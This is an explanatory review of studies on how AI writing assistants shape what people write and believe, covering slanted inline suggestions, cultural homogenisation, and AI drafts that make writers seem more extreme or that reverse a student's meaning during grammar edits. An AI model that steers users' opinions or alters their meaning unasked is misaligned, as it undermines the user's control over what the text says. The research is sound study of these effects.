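# Whether people who write and think with AI come to adopt the machine's ideas

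## What it means for influence to run from the machine to the person

People now use language models, computer programs that produce text, to draft essays, look for ideas and talk through their opinions. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and the social sciences have begun to examine cases in which an idea appears first in the model's output and ends up in the person's text, and perhaps also in what the person believes and remembers. This reverses the usual description, in which the person has the ideas and the model helps to put them into words.

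Suppose a writer is answering whether social media is good for society. The writer types an opening sentence and stops to think. About two seconds later, a suggested sentence about loneliness appears at the cursor. It seems true, and the writer writes a paragraph about loneliness, including a story about a friend who lives mostly online. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Reactive Writers*, an analysis of 1,291 sessions in which people wrote on this question. One group used an assistant that experimenters had instructed to criticise social media. Its suggestions often mentioned loneliness, and this group gave the topic a larger share of their essays than people who wrote unaided.

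A *machine-originated idea* is a claim, framing, topic or theme that the model, rather than the person, introduced into a joint piece of work. A *reversal of influence* occurs when the person takes up such an idea, elaborates it and keeps it.

### How a suggestion comes about

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of mostly human writing, and usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. To produce a sentence, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The output therefore depends on everything in the input, including the person's own words and any hidden instructions from whoever set up the tool. Many continuations would fit an opening about social media, but the writer sees one specific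 continuation.

Inline completion uses the text around the cursor to suggest a phrase or sentence, which the writer can accept with a key. In whole-draft generation, the person types a request and receives a finished text, so any argument not in the request comes from the model. In chat, the model's input is the conversation so far, and each turn can shape the next.

Developers' choices still matter a good deal within a format. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared a model that made suggestions with one that asked questions. Of the people who received suggestions, 25% did not elaborate on them and 55% added only minor details. Of those who received questions, 60% elaborated substantially on their ideas and 40% went further and added an incrementally new idea.

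### The ordinary picture

The idea that writing starts inside the writer has a long history in psychology. In 1980 John Hayes and Linda Flower proposed a model that split composing into planning, translating plans into sentences, and reviewing the result. In their model, ideas came from planning, when the topic and intended audience prompted the writer to search long-term memory. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) describes how the model changed. Transcription, or getting words onto the page, was added only in 2001 because researchers had assumed that adults do it too automatically for it to matter. Hayes later dropped planning and reviewing as separate processes, arguing that making a written plan or revising a paragraph is a small act of writing. That left a proposer that generates ideas, a translator that turns them into language, a transcriber, and an evaluator that judges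 what the others produce.

This scheme treats the writer's technology as part of the task's surroundings. That description fits a keyboard but not an inline suggestion, which arrives with the proposing, translating and transcribing already done and leaves the person to evaluate it. Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for the resulting habit of composing by judging and elaborating suggestions instead of first searching one's own memory.

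Even without AI, writers may form many of their ideas while writing. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, observe that models from the 1980s still inform current research, and object that this research concentrates on what happens after content exists. In their view, much of what a writer knows is implicit and takes shape during the writing. If they are right, a writer often has no finished idea to express, and a suggestion that arrives in a pause can take the place of a thought that had not yet formed.

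People lead in some kinds of joint writing. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) analysed 87 stories, each written by one person and one of four language models, who took ten short turns apiece. They used another language model to measure how much easier each turn was to predict given the text before it. Knowing the story so far made the models' turns easier to predict by 2.08 bits per word fragment, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. For people's turns the figure was 1.42, so people departed further from what had gone before. People's turns also had more influence on what came next. Knowing a person's turn made the model's reply easier to predict by 1.03 bits, while knowing the model's turn made the person's reply easier to predict by only 0.68.

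By these figures, the models mostly elaborated on what people introduced. The task encouraged this, since the person opened each story and both partners were told to continue from where the other had left off. Fundal and Bizzoni also had no stories written by two people, so their data can't show whether a human partner would have followed the other's lead any less. And unlike an essay about social media, fiction leaves aside what the writer believes.

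### An inverted relation

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) gives the most general statement of the idea that influence runs from the machine to the person. Social scientists debate whether language models can stand in for human participants in surveys and experiments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that this debate is about the less important direction, because the relation between the stand-in and the person has been "inverted": people have begun to use models as stand-ins for their own deliberation. They add that later models will learn from people whom earlier models have influenced.

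Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's central term is *AI delegation*, which means adopting a model's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than one would otherwise have given. Asking a chatbot for background information does not count as delegation, though acting on its answer may. They concede that nobody has yet shown such delegation to be widespread, since most of the studies they cite record intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed decisions.

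Delegation and reversal can happen together, but either can happen without the other. If a model raises the topic of loneliness and a writer thinks hard about it, checks the research and comes to agree with the model, the writer has delegated nothing, even though the topic came from the model. A person who acts on a chatbot's answer to a tax question and forgets it the next day has delegated a decision, but has not developed or kept an idea. Careful judgement protects against acting on a wrong tax answer, but it has much less effect on which topics a person considers.

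### Uptake, endorsement, persistence and source memory

Whether influence has reversed in a given case breaks down into separate questions, and researchers need different measurements for each.

*Uptake* means that the idea appears in what the person writes or says. A log of accepted suggestions records copied text but not reworded text, which is why some researchers compare the texts themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured similarity between human and AI text along several dimensions to find out which ones each format of assistance affects. Uptake can also occur when the writer disagrees. A writer who spends a paragraph refuting the sentence on loneliness has adopted its topic but not its claim.

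*Endorsement* is sincere agreement. Researchers have to measure it separately from the text, usually with a survey, because people write things they do not believe and can read a great deal of argument without changing their minds. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) recorded the opinions of 266 people before and after they either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a single model-generated statement. People's opinions barely shifted, but the position in the chatbot's output moved considerably towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information about the person enlarged both shifts. A researcher who had measured only the gap between person and chatbot would have seen it close and might have concluded that the chatbot had persuaded the person.

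*Persistence* means that the writer still holds the idea after the session ends. Testing it requires a second measurement, taken after a delay and without the assistant. *Source memory* means remembering where an idea came from. A writer who remembers that the assistant suggested loneliness can discount the idea, look for its basis or acknowledge the help. If the writer remembers only the idea, there is no particular reason to do any of these, and the writer may defend it as a long-held conviction.

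Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. An essay may contain an idea that its writer never believed, and a person may hold on to an idea for years while remembering that a chatbot produced it. Bhat and colleagues' topic counts measure uptake. They could not show that people who wrote about loneliness had changed their opinion of social media, however many such essays there were.

### Whether a model can originate anything

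One could object that the question is mistaken because a language model originates no ideas. It learns from text that people wrote, and people had blamed social media for loneliness well before any writing assistant generated that claim. On this view, the writer in the example has borrowed indirectly from other people.

The objection is right about loneliness, but it is more about who gets credit for an idea than about influence. A reader who takes an idea from a library book has taken it from outside, whether or not the book's author was the first to have it. In the experiment on social media, even the slant came from people, because the experimenters instructed the model to be critical. But the writers still encountered that slant in the model's output, and "machine-originated" means that an idea reached the person in this way.

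The objection requires a definition of "origin." An idea may be *new to this person*, who did not have it before the session. To show this, researchers need a record from before the session, such as a list of all the arguments the person can think of. Interviews afterwards are informative but weaker evidence, because they rely on the person's memory of where an idea came from, and that memory is in doubt. For example, one participant told Bhat and colleagues that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions.

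An idea may instead be *newly selected or emphasised*, meaning that the person already knew it but, without the assistant, would have left it out or given it a sentence instead of a paragraph. Another participant agreed with points that they "hadn't actually thought of at the time". A list of what the person knows would not reveal this influence, since loneliness would probably be on it. The evidence has to compare how often the topic comes up, and how much space it gets, with and without the assistant. The essays on social media mainly support this kind of influence, which resembles the influence newspapers have when they choose which issues to put on the front page.

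Finally, an idea may be *new to everyone*. To establish this, researchers must search published work, consult specialists, and have a log showing that the idea was not already in the user's request. The objection applies only to this sense, because a model that suggested only commonplace ideas could still change what many people write about.

### Ideas the person would have had anyway

Some people who write about social media will mention loneliness without any prompting. An essay that matches a model's suggestion is therefore poor evidence of influence on its own, and researchers need a comparison group to show how often writers raise the idea without a model. In the data that Bhat and colleagues used, 462 of the 1,291 writers had no assistant.

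An inline suggestion depends on what the writer has just typed, so a writer who is already planning to discuss loneliness is more likely to see a suggestion about it. Some of the match between suggestions and essays must therefore reflect the person's influence on the model. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who works with which assistant and comparing whole groups. If people with a critical assistant write more about loneliness than people with a favourable one, their prior interests are unlikely to explain the difference.

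What a result can show also depends on the comparison group. A group that writes alone lets researchers measure the effect of having an assistant at all. A group that reads a fixed statement, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, lets them test whether conversation adds anything to reading. Only a group with a human partner, which Fundal and Bizzoni lacked, lets them test whether it matters that the other party is a machine. None of these comparisons can show whether the assistant influenced a particular writer. If 20 of 100 unaided writers bring up loneliness and 50 of 100 assisted writers do, the assistant accounts for roughly 30 more essays on the topic, but nobody can tell which 30.

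Researchers often report such a difference as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of mentioning loneliness are 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the unaided writers and 50 to 50, or 1, for the assisted writers. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4, although the assisted writers' chance of mentioning loneliness is only two and a half times as high, at 50% compared with 20%.

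*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of chances, and that the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes an arthritis trial in which 59% of patients improved on the drug, against 26% on placebo. The reported odds ratio, adjusted for region, was 4.0, although improvement was only about 2.2 times as likely. If 1% of people would raise a topic unaided, an odds ratio of 4 means a rise to about 3.9%, which is nearly fourfold. If 60% would raise it unaided, the same odds ratio means a rise to about 86%.

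Bhat and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.97 for a topic appearing in an essay when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. This is a strong association, but it does not mean that writers were four times as likely to cover the topic. The ratio compares topics that appeared in a writer's suggestions with topics that did not, so part of the association may come from suggestions that followed from what the writer was already writing. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

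## How inline suggestions change what a writer writes about

Keystroke logs don't record what a writer was thinking when a suggestion appeared. To find out, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had just written about social media with an assistant that was either positive or critical about it. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking. From the answers, the researchers described reactive writing as a sequence in which a suggestion captures the writer's attention, the writer decides whether to include it based on whether they agree with it, and then personalizes what they included.

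### From suggestion to paragraph

A long enough pause in typing triggers a suggestion, which can capture the writer's attention when they may well be working out what to say next. One participant had paused to compose a thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People found the text hard to ignore because it appeared at the cursor, where they were already looking. Participants also said judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one.

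Participants decided whether to keep a suggestion by whether they agreed with it. "My thought process was if I agreed with it, I would leave it in," one explained. Another applied a lower standard and kept sentences that merely didn't contradict the planned argument. Fluent prose also made people more willing to accept suggestions. One person took the vocabulary as a sign that whoever wrote the sentence had researched the topic. After several acceptable suggestions, some people began accepting them before reading to the end.

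In post-hoc personalization, the writer accepts the assistant's idea and then fits it to their own voice and experience. Participants shortened sentences, swapped in words they use more often, and added examples, but they usually kept the central claim. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one said. Another accepted the assistant's general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt that it needed a reason, and supplied one from personal experience.

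These accounts come from memory, and the interview may have shaped them. The interviewers stopped the replay at suggestions, and one of their sample questions asked where an idea had come from and named the suggestion as a possible source. This could have led people to credit the assistant with more than it contributed. But the replay also gave them something specific to recall, and several described influence they had not noticed while writing.

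### Why agreement is a weak filter

A writer who asks "What do I think?" has to search memory, and tends to find what matters most to them or what they have experienced. Asking "Do I agree?" only requires judging a sentence that is already there, and people can agree with far more than they would think to say. For example, someone might come up with three points about social media unaided but agree with fifteen out of twenty that someone else read out. If that person writes by accepting suggestions they agree with, any of the fifteen can get into the essay, and the assistant largely determines which ones do.

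One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The critical assistant suggested sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong!" That was a reasonable test for each sentence, but the participant judged them one at a time and shifted the balance of the essay without ever deciding to.

Participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One denied being influenced by the assistant, pointing out that they had turned down some of its suggestions. But being able to reject suggestions did not let participants choose which ideas the assistant offered.

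Writers can also miss a system's slant when they agree with it, because they have little reason to wonder what it has left out. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes people who wrote film reviews with a system that favoured either positive or negative phrases. Writers whose opinion of the film matched the slant mostly failed to notice it until the researchers told them afterwards. Writers whose opinion differed were more likely to notice.

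A suggestion can influence what a writer writes about even when the writer rejects it. In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, two participants disagreed with the assistant's suggestions and responded by arguing against them. One said that a positive suggestion was "making me want to argue against this."

Media researchers use the term *agenda-setting* for the way news coverage affects which issues the public considers important, even when it doesn't change anyone's position. Bhat and colleagues argue that inline suggestions work in much the same way, because writers can evaluate only the ideas they see. The comparison goes somewhat beyond their data. Agenda-setting research is about which issues people consider important, whereas the logs record what people wrote about for about four minutes. Someone could write about addiction and still consider privacy the bigger problem.

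### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

The logs came from an experiment that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues reported in 2023 in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The experiment also measured participants' opinions after the task. For the new analysis, Bhat and colleagues had a language model sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health, and loneliness and isolation.

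People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but they finished in only about 7.5% less time than people who wrote alone (about 249 seconds compared with 269). If they had used suggestions only to save typing, they should have saved much more time. Reading the suggestions took up part of the difference. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. When the researchers simulated where suggestions would have appeared in the unaided sessions, the pauses added up to only 72 seconds, so the assistant seems to have lengthened people's pauses by almost 40 seconds. The logs don't show whether someone spent a pause reading the suggestion or thinking about something else, but the longer pauses fit what people said in the interviews.

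The essays also followed the suggestions in topic. "Addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays written with that assistant. The writers typed about half of that text themselves.

Suppose a topic has a 20% chance of appearing in an essay when the writer has seen no suggestion about it, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97, the odds ratio for a suggested topic, gives odds of about 0.99, or a chance of about 50%. Some of that increase is automatic, because anyone who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction has an essay that mentions addiction.

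Bhat and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for only the words that people typed themselves, and the odds ratio fell to 1.65. With the same starting chance of 20%, that raises the chance to about 29%, an increase of nine percentage points instead of thirty. For a rarer topic with a starting chance of 5%, the chance rises to about 17% for the whole essay and about 8% for self-typed text.

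The smaller ratio is more interesting because copying alone cannot produce it. Each additional suggestion on a topic was also associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished essay, about two of them typed by the writer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* likewise found influence beyond copying. People who had seen an AI suggestion wrote texts that resembled it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment about particular points, though similarity in overall meaning did not rise consistently. The resemblance was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline.

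### Which way the influence runs

Suggestions depend partly on what the writer has already typed, so none of these correlations can establish whether the suggestions influenced the writer or the writer influenced the suggestions. This problem affects the ratio for self-typed words as much as the ratio for the whole essay.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups, each of more than 400 people, gives cleaner evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

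The two assistants favoured different sides as well as different topics, so either difference could have affected what people wrote about. A writer nudged towards criticism would need harms to write about, and might have thought of addiction without seeing it suggested. To separate the two effects, researchers need an assistant that favours a topic without favouring a side.

In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website. Each person wrote with suggestions from one of three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further on sentences about hobbies, work or hosting. People with the hobbies version wrote an average of 19.6 words about their interests and 5.6 about work and education, compared with 7.3 and 14.3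 for people with the work version. The effect on hosting was weaker, probably because the task led everyone to write about it.

The difference in words about hobbies remained after Poddar and colleagues adjusted for how many suggested words each person had accepted. This suggests that some people wrote more about a topic because they had seen it in suggestions. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups because the amount of text people accepted was not randomly assigned. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic also knew which version each person had used, which could have affected how they sorted borderline cases.

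### Earlier experiments with predictive text

The effect is older than chatbots. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews on their phones. The researchers set the keyboard's suggestions of words and short phrases to favour positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That difference was about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant.

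Negative content did not change significantly. The "negative" setting may have been too weak, since even its phrases were slightly positive on average. Arnold and colleagues had tried to remove this slant by training their system on equal numbers of reviews at every star rating, but its phrases were still more positive than what reviewers had written.

The same researchers then studied a task that involved no opinion, comparing image captions that people wrote with different kinds of predictive text. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos report in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted.

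### Suggestions that carry cultural norms

In the experiments on social media, self-presentation and restaurant reviews, researchers deliberately built a slant into the assistant. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, did not add one. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random selection of people in each country received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

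Among participants who had suggestions, the suggestions supplied 53% of the text for Indians and 42% for Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster than people without suggestions, so some inline tools save more than the small amount of time saved in the social media sessions.

Inline suggestions made Indian and American texts on the same subject more alike. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between the two countries rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided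 Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests also make them look more certain than they are, because the tests treat every pair of texts as a separate observation even though each text appears in dozens of pairs.

In a second test, which did not use the pairs, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a text whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from about 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. Even the unaided emails didn't mention foods or festivals, so the change must be in how people phrased and justified a request.

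The changes are easier to see in the essays on festivals and food. One unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An assisted essay mentioned lamps and fireworks but left out the worship and ended on gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth." An unaided essay on biryani named a regional style, nutmeg and three accompaniments, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices." Agarwal and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote the two essays in each pair.

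Suggestions had less effect on which festival or food people chose. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No unaided Indian participant chose sushi, but three assisted essays were about sushi. Among the Indian participants, 3 of the 24 unaided and 5 of the 36 assisted chose Christmas, which is nearly the same share. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but with groups this small the difference could be chance.

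A likely explanation is that people know their favourite festival before they start typing, but few have decided how to describe Diwali in 50 words. Suggestions would therefore affect the description more than the choice of festival. By the same reasoning, an assistant has a lot of room to influence which topics appear in an essay on whether social media is good for society, since many writers begin with an opinion but no list of topics.

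### Writers who resisted

Three of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. One, a trained writer, found that it jumped to examples before the overview was finished. This writer typed quickly to keep suggestions from appearing, which worked but removed the pauses in which a writer might think. Another considered the suggestions an average view of social media and wanted to write from personal experience. The third noticed that the assistant was consistently positive and resolved not to use its text. This person rejected the assistant's opinion most firmly, but was also one of the two whose counterarguments took up the topics it raised.

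High rejection rates are poor evidence of this kind of resistance. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants with suggestions accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 they were shown. But the assistant requested a suggestion after a pause of a tenth of a second, and more than two thirds of the rejected ones disappeared within half a second because the person kept typing, probably before many people had read them.

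Resistance is easier to see when suggestions go against what a writer expects. Baumler and Daumé (2024, *When Stereotypes GTG*) had 414 people continue short stories, most of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words. The suggestions fitted gender stereotypes in some stories and went against them in others. Without suggestions, people wrote nearly 15 stories with a male president for every story with a female one. When the keyboard suggested a woman, the ratio fell to about 2.4. For doctors it fell from 6.3 to 1.2. These are large shifts from single words, but women never outnumbered men in stereotypically male roles in any scenario, even though all the suggestions were for women.

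Writers also rejected suggested words that went against the stereotype more often than words that fitted it. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype did not significantly change the characters' gender, presumably because most people would have written a male president anyway. Baumler and Daumé conclude that removing a model's bias would only partly remove the bias from the stories people write with it.

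Reminding writers that the assistant has a point of view might help them resist its suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the United States, using the writing tasks from the earlier Indian-American experiment. Indians again relied more on suggestions, which made up 44% of their text and 18% of the Americans'. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's "values," which the researchers made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on subjects such as family, trust and religion.

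Reliance on the assistant was about 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw a chart, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of them. In that group, 24% of the text came from the assistant, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and the essays were also less alike. The chart may not explain the whole difference, because this group answered the 15 questions about their own values after writing, whereas people who saw no chart answered them before. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the same chart, and its reliance was not significantly lower than that of people who saw no chart.

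## How writers approve AI drafts that say something different

A writer who uses inline suggestions judges one phrase or sentence at a time. When a model writes or revises a whole passage, a single decision can cover a hundred words or more. Commercial tools often bundle changes this way. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), they list their proposed revisions and prompt the writer once to choose which to accept. The writer can still change anything, but to notice that a draft has strengthened a claim or dropped a doubt, they have to compare it with an opinion they may never have put into words.

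In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people state their opinion first, so that the researchers could compare the draft with it.

### What writers accepted

The researchers recruited 1,501 adults in the UK and gave each three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o) then produced another paragraph from just one of these: the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose the version they preferred for explaining that opinion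 to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63% of the 4,503 cases and their own in about 16%, with no preference in the rest. Convenience doesn't explain this well, since they had already written a paragraph themselves. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

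The editing rate stayed below 30% even when the model had received only the rating, a single number, and most writers approved the paragraph it produced. The model had supplied every argument in those paragraphs, since a rating contains no reasons. Many of the arguments probably matched reasons the writer had just listed, because the same few points come up in most political debates.

### What readers inferred

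Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Each judged ten paragraphs and answered questions about the text and whoever wrote it. The main comparison left out cases in which the writer had preferred their own version, so it covers drafts that people might have sent.

On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinion and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also rated these versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and thought the writers were more optimistic and less angry. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high for the AI-assisted versions. All three models changed readers' impressions in mostly the same directions.

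The shift in extremity was small for any one paragraph, but its size depended on what the model received. Averaged over 20 of the scales, readers' impressions changed by 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and by 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the change was 6.0 points if it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was asked to "rewrite" it. The bullet points made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because a list of reasons contains little about how firmly someone holds a view, so the model writes in its usual tone.

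Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the changes matter to readers. In a game with real money, 802 people could share 20 pence with the writer of a paragraph, and they gave AI-assisted writers about 1.6 pence more. Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs. This advantage appeared only where the AI version had changed readers' impressions a lot. The writers' own paragraphs may also have been weakest in those cases, so better writing could explain some of the advantage.

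### Warnings, instructions and reranking

When asked how acceptable they would find each of these changes, writers gave an average of 81 out of 100 to seeming clearer, but only 35 to seeming more extreme. They may not have known that AI could make them seem more extreme, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them one of three warnings, both before they edited the draft and before they chose a version. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, another was only that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and the third covered all four effects.

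None of the warnings significantly changed how often people edited the draft or preferred it. Without a warning, writers edited 23% of drafts and preferred 58%. Each group had only 150 to 185 writers, so the test could have missed a small effect. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. But writers may have understood the general tendency and failed to spot it in the paragraph in front of them, because the warning did not point to any particular sentence. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) similarly reports that telling people a scientific abstract was AI-generated did not lead them to edit it significantly more.

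If writers don't correct the drafts, developers could try to make the drafts more faithful. In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers added a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's position. The increase in extremity went from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not a statistically significant improvement. (The increase was larger here than in the first study because the models worked only from bullet points.)

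A more elaborate method, called reranking, worked better. The researchers used their earlier data to train two reward models, which score text. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme readers would find a paragraph the writer wrote unaided. For each request, the assistant generated ten paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's, with a heavier penalty for being too extreme than for not being extreme enough.

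Reranking cut the increase in extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points, but writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. The chosen paragraphs added less of the confidence and clarity that writers had wanted. Readers who find a writer more extreme also tend to find them more confident, so it is hard to reduce one without the other. For example, deleting "perhaps" can make a writer seem both surer and more extreme.

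### Essays that avoid taking a side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini in a chat window however they liked. About half of those 55 avoided the model or used it mainly for information and feedback, and the others used it to generate much of the text.

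The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40 out of 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 68 out of 100 essays by heavy users would be. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone.

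The heavy users chose to rely on the model, which weakens the comparison. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case their essays would have been more neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but the neutrality result applies only to the heavy users.

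One of the published chats shows how hard it is to tell whether a position came from the writer or the AI. The participant asked for ideas and received a list of ten, one of which was that money matters less for happiness once people have met their basic needs. The participant then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring happiness. The participant may already have held this view, as many people do, or may have taken it from the list. The idea for the conclusion more clearly came from the list, whose last entry suggested speculating about universal basic income and AI's effect on work. The participant asked for a conclusion on that topic.

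### Edits that should preserve meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether asking a model only to correct a finished text is safer than asking it to write one. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a first draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

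The researchers used the same kind of numerical measure of meaning as Agarwal and colleagues. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The researchers report shifts even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the new sentence makes little sense.

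The evidence on grammar edits is weaker than this example suggests. The models usually received the expert's comments along with the request, and those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that follows them will change the content, even if the request is only for grammar edits. On one of the researchers' measures, the average shift from grammar edits was between 0.010 and 0.013 without the comments, compared with 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini when the comments were included. The supposedly minimal edits are also a poor test of whether models limit their changes, because the prompt included an instruction to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

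An AI edit can preserve one part of a message's meaning while losing another. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four small models to polish messages without changing their meaning, then compared the versions using trained classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B replaced about 36% of the text. It kept the topic and the overall positive or negative sentiment almost intact, but after polishing, the classifier's ranking of messages by hostility matched human ratings only 42% as well as before. Another model, Qwen3-14B, changed only about 10% of the text and preserved nearly all of the signals the classifiers measured. A writer who checks only the topic of a polished complaint could approve it without noticing that it sounds less angry.

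### Why the drafts can be both more neutral and more opinionated

The two main results come from quite different comparisons:

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A specific political proposition | Whether money leads to happiness |
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the participant typed |
| Texts compared | Two paragraphs from the same writer | Essays by different people |
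| Who judged the position | Human readers, on a scale | GPT-4o, as for, against or neutral |
| Result with AI | Writers seemed more extreme and confident | More essays were neutral |

The model's input is probably the most important difference. In the political study, the model always had some indication of which side the writer was on. The essay writers could begin with an open question, and the model could reply with considerations on both sides.

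*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested how models write with and without a position to argue for. It combined 212 political issues with realistic requests for essays, articles and other texts. When the request named an issue but took no side, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts on 69 issues, including the impact of social media on society, and consistently favoured one side on 111 others. When the request included a position, the model usually argued for it, though it often added a brief point for the other side. It was consistently positive on 79% of issues when asked to be positive, and consistently negative on 93% when asked to be negative. The participants writing about money used this same model, which can produce a balanced or one-sided essay depending on the request.

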